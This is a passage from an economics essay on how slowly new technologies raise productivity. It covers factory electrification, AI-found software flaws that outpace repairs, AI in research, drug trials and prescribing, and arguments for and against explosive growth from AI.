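The large gains came once each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then place machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft. Factories could have a single storey and lighter walls, and one department could stop for repairs while the rest kept going. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that productivity in American manufacturing grew more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929, after three decades in which it grew less than 1 percent a year. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries,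 so the cause must have been something most factories shared.

David and Wright blame much of the delay on old factories that still worked. Suppose a steam-powered factory costs $100,000 a year to run and an electric one $80,000, and building either costs the equivalent of $30,000 a year. Someone building a new factory would choose electricity, at a total of $110,000 a year instead of $130,000. But the owner of an existing steam factory has already paid for the building, so switching would raise the yearly cost from $100,000 to $110,000. However much research is done into motors, it makes sense to keep the old factory until the saving grows or the building wears out.

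Laws and finance also mattered. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, studied individual factories in North Carolina, where the share of textile mills using electricity rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent in 1926. Those that switched became more productive than those that didn't. Corporations switched more readily than partnerships or single owners, probably because they could raise money more easily. Being near a hydroelectric plant made switching more likely, but only within about 30 kilometres. Electricity became much cheaper from about 1914, partly because utilities largely escaped control by town governments and could build regional networks.

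The boom of the 1920s had other causes. The end of mass immigration from Europe made labour expensive, which gave owners another reason to redesign their factories. Damron cites estimates that electrification accounted for between a quarter and a half of manufacturing's productivity growth in that decade. Even a quarter is a large share, and most of that gain came some forty years after the first power stations.

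### Software flaws that AI finds faster than people fix them

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source programmers access to its Mythos model so they can find security flaws before attackers do. By 2 November Anthropic had counted 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Volunteers maintain much of this software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public register marked 217 of the flaws as fixed, and that Anthropic had told the maintainers about 4,866 more.

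The figure of 217 is too low. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that Anthropic separately counts 629 patched flaws, including some whose maintainers never answered the report. That is still less than 2 percent of the findings, and about an eighth of those Anthropic had reported. The backlog is also growing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 11,813 new findings between 8 September and 2 November, or about 215 a day, and only 15 newly marked as fixed. VulnCheck sells data on security flaws and chose the lower count of fixes, but fixes lag far behind findings on either count.

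Findings that don't matter account for some of the gap. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, reviewed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability. Anthropic says outside firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they checked, but they had checked only about 6,400, and the figure counts duplicates and problems that maintainers chose not to fix. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step".

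Software repairs are held up by a shortage of people who know a program well enough to judge a report and have the authority to change the code. Writing the repair seldom causes the delay. Serious flaws took about two weeks to patch on average, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Mozilla, which has its own staff and controls its own code, fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox.

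### Businesses and laboratories that already use AI

A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), and more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms do. AI has reached this level four years after the release of ChatGPT, much faster than electric motors spread. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because David's 5 percent is a share of all the power that drove machines, while a business counts as using AI even if it only drafts a few letters with it. The mill in Taftville similarly used electricity without moving its looms.

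AI companies should be the quickest to reorganise, since they know the technology best and need almost no one's permission to change how they work. Even at these companies, the gains are uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those involving writing the code that serves models to users.

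Suppose a project needs ten hours of monitoring and ten hours of coding, and people do whatever the agents fail to finish. People then spend 2.1 hours on monitoring and 7.5 on code, or 9.6 hours instead of 20. The project goes only about twice as fast, even if the agents take no time and nobody has to check their work. This is a small example of the bottleneck formula, but the cause is a gap in what AI can do rather than a slow institution. That gap may close soon, because the overall success rate was only 23 percent in March.

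### Waiting for biology and waiting for permission

On 9 September 2026 Insilico Medicine gave rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with AI, to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial. Phase 3 is the large final test before a company applies for approval. The company says in its announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, that this is the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

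People could shorten only part of the wait for a new treatment's approval. Treatment in a trial has to last until untreated patients get measurably worse, but the time it takes to recruit patients, sign contracts with hospitals and review the results depends on rules and staff. Suppose recruitment takes 18 months, the last patient needs 12 months of treatment, and analysis and review take another 18. If AI and a willing regulator cut each 18-month stage to one month, the total would fall from 48 months to 14, making approval 3.4 times as fast. Removing both stages entirely would make it only four times as fast.

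Rules about who may prescribe drugs are easier to change. On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions after the prescriptions are issued, and after that they check a weekly sample. The AI can prescribe only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

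Each stage ends after a set number of patients rather than on a set date, so a popular service could finish them all quickly. Each stage also produces evidence for relaxing the rule. But the pilot covers a mild condition in one state, and mistakes with acne creams usually show up soon and do little harm. Regulators would have good reason to move more slowly with a drug whose side effects appear after five years, so biology can limit how quickly rules change as well as how quickly experiments run.

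Biology mostly imposes fixed delays, which postpone inventions without reducing how many arrive each year. The shortage of reviewers in Project Glasswing reduces the number of repairs, but organisations can fix it by training or hiring more people. Biological delays slow progress more when each discovery depends on the one before. If researchers need the result of one three-year trial to design the next, they can complete only three rounds in a decade, however many trials they run at once.

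### Whether AI could shorten the wait

AI may help to redesign organisations as well as invent things for them. A French mill owner of 1806 could test a layout only by building it, whereas AI could compare thousands of layouts in simulation before anyone built one. AI already helps businesses to repair their software. They used another Anthropic product, Claude Security, to patch 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. By November, open-source maintainers had made 629 patches for Project Glasswing's findings, less than a third as many. The businesses were working on their own code, so they didn't need to persuade a stranger to accept the change.

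Simulation helps less when a change needs people's agreement. Mill owners took two generations to work out how to pay and supervise workers, partly because workers objected. French spinners were still striking over piece rates and long hours in the 1820s and 1830s. AI could suggest better contracts, but those who stood to lose would still have to agree to them. If AI replaced the workers altogether, factories would largely avoid this problem, but it might reappear in politics.

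New firms can also avoid the habits and old equipment of existing ones. The French evidence strongly supports this, since most of the improvement came from new mills rather than reformed ones. Replacing nearly all the old mills still took more than thirty years, because new owners needed successful mills to copy and money to build their own. A start-up can compete with an old mill, but it cannot set up a rival drug regulator. Even a modern owner had to wait for the grid if the factory was 100 kilometres from the nearest power station.

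Later technologies have spread faster. Electricity took about 40 years to have its main effect on productivity, half as long as steam, and Crafts finds that computers were quicker still. They added 0.68 percentage points a year to growth in American output per worker between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever did in Britain. AI needs less new equipment in each workplace than steam or electricity did, because most offices already have computers and an internet connection. However, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) finds that countries adopt a technology after an average delay of 42 years, and that non-Western countries then use it only about half as intensively as Western ones.

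If the delay halved again, to 20 years, most inventions from an extremely fast decade would come into wide use in the two decades after it, which would still be a remarkable acceleration. But this assumes that people can absorb a hundred years' worth of inventions as easily as they absorb a single invention. American factories took 40 years to reorganise around the electric motor, without having to adapt to several equally important technologies in the same decade with the same managers, builders and lenders.

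## Whether the Industrial Revolution makes a tenfold acceleration more likely

The growth rate of British income per person rose about fifteenfold between the late Middle Ages and the nineteenth century. Some people who expect explosive growth from AI treat this as a precedent, since a growth rate that has jumped more than tenfold once could do so again. The strength of the precedent depends on how one measures the jump and on whether AI could replace labour as coal and machines once replaced land.

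### The argument from precedent

Most people react to a forecast of 20 percent growth a year with disbelief. Defenders of such forecasts reply that people in the eighteenth century would have found modern growth just as absurd, and would have been wrong. They are right about the history. Business Insider's *An Amazing Chart On Energy Use During The Industrial Revolution* recounts that Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo all dismissed the possibility of prolonged growth. Smith and Ricardo reasoned that labour and capital could increase, but the land that supplied almost every material could not. In 1817, when cotton mills and steam engines were already running, Ricardo wrote that the laws of nature would make the resulting stagnation permanent.

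These economists correctly identified the scarce input but wrongly assumed that nothing could replace it. Someone who thinks growth must stay low today because the workforce grows slowly may be making the same mistake about labour.

However, the precedent shows only that such a jump can happen. If farming and industry count as two jumps in 10,000 years, the chance of one starting in any given decade is about 1 in 500, so almost all of the case for a jump soon must come from what AI can do. Electricity and computers also changed how most people work, but they did not raise growth anywhere near tenfold. An IMF article (2025) argues that economics and history should make us wary of extreme predictions about technology.

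Britain's acceleration was also slow. In the figures Clancy uses, growth began to rise after 1652 and settled at its new rate by 1850, with the growth rate doubling about every 50 years. At that pace, a rise from 2 percent a year to 20 percent would take about 170 years. People who expect AI to produce the same rise within a decade or two are predicting a much more abrupt acceleration than the Industrial Revolution.

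### A large ratio from a small base

The fifteenfold figure is a ratio, and ratios are unreliable when the starting number is close to zero. The table applies three changes in Britain's growth rate to an economy that grows 2 percent a year today, first as ratios and then as differences in percentage points.

| | Before, percent a year | After, percent a year | Same ratio today | Same difference today |
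|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person, 1252–1652 and 1850–1913 (Clancy) | 0.07 | 1.02 | 29 percent | 3.0 percent |
| Income per person, 1270s–1700 and 1870–1913 (Broadberry) | 0.18 | 0.8 | 9 percent | 2.6 percent |
| Total GDP, 1270s–1700 (Broadberry) and Britain's strongest years (Rinehart) | 0.22 | 2.3 | 21 percent | 4.1 percent |

Most of the fall in the projected growth rate, from 29 percent to 9, comes from moving the end of the early period from 1652 to 1700. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, found that the trend in income per person was flat before the 1660s, and that growth then accelerated twice, once before the Industrial Revolution and once after it. On that estimate, trend growth in the early period was zero, so the ratio of later to early growth is undefined and cannot be used to project future growth.

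The differences are much more stable, ranging from 0.6 to 2.1 percentage points. Rinehart points out that Britain's growth in its strongest years, in the mid-19th century, was about what Americans are used to today, although its effects over a century were enormous.

Whether to use the ratio or the difference depends on what causes growth, which we can't determine from one past acceleration. If a larger economy grows proportionally faster, as in Roodman's curve, the ratio makes sense. If technology improves by equal steps that occasionally get larger, as Philippon argues, the difference is closer to the truth.

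### Clancy's comparison with ordinary good and bad years

Clancy thinks the argument from precedent is overstated, and tests it against growth in individual years. Ten times Britain's earlier average growth rate was only 0.7 percent, and he finds that years with growth that high were relatively common at the start of the Industrial Revolution. In the modern world, a year of growth at ten times the world's long-run average is much rarer.

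Suppose that yearly growth in pre-industrial Britain followed a bell curve with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 4 percentage points. Growth would then have exceeded 0.7 percent in about 44 years out of 100, so an eighteenth-century farmer would have lived through many years of growth as fast as the growth that was coming. In a modern economy with average growth of 2 percent and a standard deviation of 2 points, a year of 20 percent growth would be nine standard deviations above average, and hardly anybody in a rich country has seen one.

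Clancy then uses the same yardstick to project a similar jump onto the present. In outline, the calculation is

growth after a similar jump = average growth today + (rise in British growth ÷ standard deviation then) × standard deviation today

With the invented figures above, the rise of 0.95 points was about a quarter of a standard deviation. A quarter of today's 2 points is about 0.5, so growth would rise from 2 percent to 2.5 percent. Clancy's own figures give about 2.8 percent a year for the richest economies, which is faster than today but far below a tenfold increase.

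The first part of this argument is a good answer to people who say that modern growth would once have seemed as incredible as 20 percent growth does now. But Smith and Ricardo, who had seen plenty of good years, doubted that growth could continue for generations, and no earlier run of good years had prepared them for that. If yearly swings are independent and have a standard deviation of 4 points, their average over a century has a standard deviation of 0.4 points (4 divided by the square root of 100), so a lasting rise of 0.95 points is more than two standard deviations.

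The figure of 2.8 percent is harder to defend, because harvests caused many of the old swings, and a wet summer is not evidence of how fast people can invent. If England's weather had been steadier and the standard deviation had been 2 points instead of 4, the same Industrial Revolution would count as twice as large a jump, and the projection in the example would rise from 2.5 percent to about 3. Errors in the medieval figures may also make the old swings look larger than they were, which would lower the projection further.

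Industrialisation also helped to reduce the standard deviation of growth, because most people no longer depend on the harvest. Multiplying by today's small standard deviation therefore makes a low projection likely from the start. Clancy's projection is best read as showing that the fifteenfold ratio is only one of several ways to measure the jump, and it sets no upper limit on what AI could do.

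### AI workers that investment can multiply

A case for explosive growth does not need the ratio if it identifies a cause. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) proposed one in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review they wrote for the research group Epoch AI. Companies can use their profits to build more machines but not more people. If AI could do everything workers do, companies could also increase the supply of labour by building more AI systems.

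Suppose investors add 10 percent to everything that money can buy, including research. Estimates by Bloom and his co-authors imply that 10 percent more research effort eventually raises productivity by about 3.2 percent, even though ideas get harder to find. Today the extra machines and buildings might raise output by another 3 percent. The total of 6.2 percent is less than the 10 percent invested, so each round of investment pays for a smaller one and growth doesn't keep accelerating. If money can also buy AI workers, the inputs alone might raise output by nearly 10 percent. The productivity gain brings the total to about 13 percent, so the next round is larger. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth keeps accelerating as long as the inputs alone raise output by more than 6.8 percent. This leaves considerable room for inputs that nobody can increase, such as land.

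Their second model has no technological progress at all. AI workers and people together supply 70 percent of the value of output, and other capital supplies the rest. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. At a savings rate of 20 percent, the limit is about $15,000. At 40 percent it is about $40,000. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the actual cost from the human brain, which by one best guess performs about 3 × 10²² calculations a year. In 2023 a dollar's worth of hardware could do 2 × 10¹⁸ calculations a year, so matching a brain would take about $15,000 of hardware. A machine that replaced an average American worker at that price would pay for itself within months, and its owner could then buy more.

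The result is sensitive to the price of an AI worker. If it were ten times higher, growth in this model would fall to about a fifth of the original rate, or no more than 6 percent a year. The $15,000 estimate covers only thinking, and assumes software as efficient as the brain. Replacing a plumber or a nurse would also take a robot body, so robots would have to be cheap as well. In the model, AI workers can make up for a shortage of other capital fairly easily. If they can't in practice, the bottleneck formula discussed earlier applies, and growth slows as the other inputs run short.

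In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu gave about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century. They warned that their models extend economic theory far beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested it. They also accepted that people who consider institutions more fundamental than labour should be less confident that a larger workforce is enough. But they found the basic argument persuasive even if it is a poor account of economic history, because it depends only on what happens once companies can build workers.

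### Replacing labour as Britain replaced land

*Explosive growth from substitution* connects this reasoning to the Industrial Revolution. It starts from Bouscasse and colleagues' finding that much of the rise in output growth came from land becoming less important. The essay argues that scarce land held back the growth of towns and early industry between 1600 and 1800, until steam and coal loosened the constraint. Scarce labour might similarly have constrained the growth of the information economy from 1970 until AI arrived.

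Erdil and Besiroglu's arithmetic gives the parallel some support. In a Malthusian economy labour grows along with output, and only land is fixed. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate land's weight in production at 0.54 for the years before the Industrial Revolution. At that weight, 10 percent more of every input except land would have raised output by 4.6 percent, or by 7.8 percent with the gain from ideas, which is too little to make growth self-reinforcing. By 1860 land's weight had fallen to 0.29, and the same calculation gives 10.3 percent, which is just enough. The calculation applies an estimate about modern American research to Victorian England, so the closeness to 10 means little. Still, it illustrates how a gradual fall in the importance of one scarce input could move an economy from slowing to accelerating growth.

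"Explosive" is a generous word for what followed in Britain, but replacing labour could have a larger effect, because people earn most of the income in a modern economy. In a standard growth model, once investment has caught up,

growth of income per person = growth of productivity ÷ labour's share of income

| Labour's share of income | Growth of income per person if productivity grows 1 percent a year |
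|---|---|
| 60 percent | 1.7 percent |
| 30 percent | 3.3 percent |
| 10 percent | 10 percent |

Halving labour's share only doubles growth, so double-digit growth requires AI to replace nearly all labour, unless productivity also speeds up. The economy would approach these rates slowly because it would first have to build the machines. *Explosive growth from substitution* makes the same point against people who expect explosive growth from software alone.

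Labour's share has not fallen much so far in the 2020s, and labour has far more uses than farmland had. The essay therefore proposes measuring labour's share in AI's own supply chain. Suppose a company sells an AI service for $100 and pays its staff $20, a chip maker $50 and a power company $30. If 30 percent of the chip maker's costs and 20 percent of the power company's ultimately go to workers, labour receives $20 + $15 + $6, or $41 of the $100. If that figure fell towards zero while AI grew to supply most of the economy, output would no longer depend on the number of people.

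This is sensible to measure, since researchers can study each part of the supply chain separately without guessing what future AI will be able to do. A supply chain that used almost no labour would be strong evidence that explosive growth was possible. But we could infer little about the next ten years from a high labour share today, because AI might learn to do the chip engineers' jobs fairly suddenly.

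### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas agree that nothing in growth theory rules out an explosion. They point out that an ordinary textbook model produces one if AI lets capital replace labour, because more machines then no longer run up against a shortage of workers. Their objection is that such models rely on five assumptions, all of which must hold:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
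- People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, instead of on personal services, scarce physical goods or anything else that still needs human work.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

If the five assumptions were independent and each had a 70 percent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be 17 percent (0.7⁵). But they are not independent, because AI that could automate research could probably automate a lot of other work too. The chance that those two assumptions both hold is therefore higher than multiplying their separate chances would give. The fifth assumption may not be necessary, since Erdil and Besiroglu's second model reaches 30 percent growth with no improvement in technology.

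The third assumption, which concerns spending, is easy to overlook. Unlike a million new workers, a million AI systems would have no wages to spend. The Bennett School of Public Policy reports that in Anthropic's "extreme" scenario, growth is 15.4 percent a year, while unemployment reaches 12 percent overall and 18 percent among people who do mental work. High unemployment doesn't make fast growth impossible, because the owners of AI could spend the money themselves or invest it in more machines. But growth would then depend on what a smaller group of people wanted to buy.

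Moll and Imas also advise people to consider how rich a country would become before predicting its growth rate. Even at 4.7 percent a year, within their baseline of 4 to 5 percent, Americans would be twice as rich in 15 years. At 16.6 percent, they would be ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This is a useful check on careless forecasts, but it relies on the same sense of absurdity that misled people before. In 1800 a twentyfold rise in incomes would have sounded ridiculous, yet it happened, though it took two centuries.

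The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Moll and Imas limit their claim to the next 10 to 15 years and decline to argue about 2080 or 2100, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu give even odds of explosive growth by 2100. Both would be right if growth stayed below 10 percent until 2040 and exploded later. Erdil and Besiroglu had also answered some objections in advance. They thought that people who expect a strong preference for human-made goods and services often fail to imagine AI that can do any job, and that regulators could stop explosive growth only through lasting cooperation among countries.

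The sharper disagreement is with the AI companies. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told finance officials in Bangkok that one of the company's models projected that American output would rise almost 50 percent by 2030 under certain conditions, according to Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026). Output would go from just over $30 trillion to $44 trillion, which is about 10 percent growth a year for four years. Clark admitted that this "sounds very outlandish". Moll and Imas have bet that American income per person will grow less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They would still win if growth reached 10 percent, so the bet tests only the most extreme forecasts.

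Most forecasters expect less than either side does. *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes Ezra Karger and colleagues' survey of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting and 401 members of the public. Even if AI advanced rapidly, only the AI specialists expected growth above 4 percent a year. They may be promoting their own industry, or they may know more about what is coming. Smith and Ricardo show that the best economists of an age can agree and be wrong. That is a reason to be less certain of a low forecast, but it doesn't particularly support a high one.

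### How fast invention and modest GDP growth can go together

Even if AI researchers delivered a century of progress in a decade, GDP might grow far more slowly than 10 percent a year. Suppose the inventions are useful in a quarter of the economy, where productivity grows 10.5 percent a year, enough for a century's normal gain in ten years. Productivity elsewhere grows 1 percent. Growth overall is then

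0.25 × 10.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 3.4 percent a year

Overall growth falls further if people spend less of their income on the things that have become cheap. Once the improving quarter shrinks to a tenth of spending, overall growth is only about 2 percent, even though invention is as fast as before. Economists call this the Baumol effect. *AI anxiety* predicts that spending will move towards health care, education and in-person services, where output depends most on human time.

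The Korea Times opinion article *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) uses similar arithmetic to dismiss the hopes for AI. Manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20 percent of the American and British economies, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by only 20 percent. But if that happened over ten years, it would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth and nearly double the present American rate. The spread of broadband in the late 1990s added about one point to American growth, as the Bennett School of Public Policy notes. AI's effect could therefore be larger than that of any recent technology, though still far too small for explosive growth.

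People may also take part of the gain as free time. The economist Dietrich Vollrath, whom *AI anxiety* cites, points out that households often work less as they become richer. If output per hour rose 5 percent a year and people cut their hours by 2 percent a year, GDP would grow only about 3 percent a year. That figure would understate how much better off people were, since they would have chosen the shorter hours.

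Some inventions barely register in GDP. If AI found a cheap pill that prevented dementia, families would gain years of healthy life together, while the statistics would record the sale of the pills and a fall in spending on care homes.
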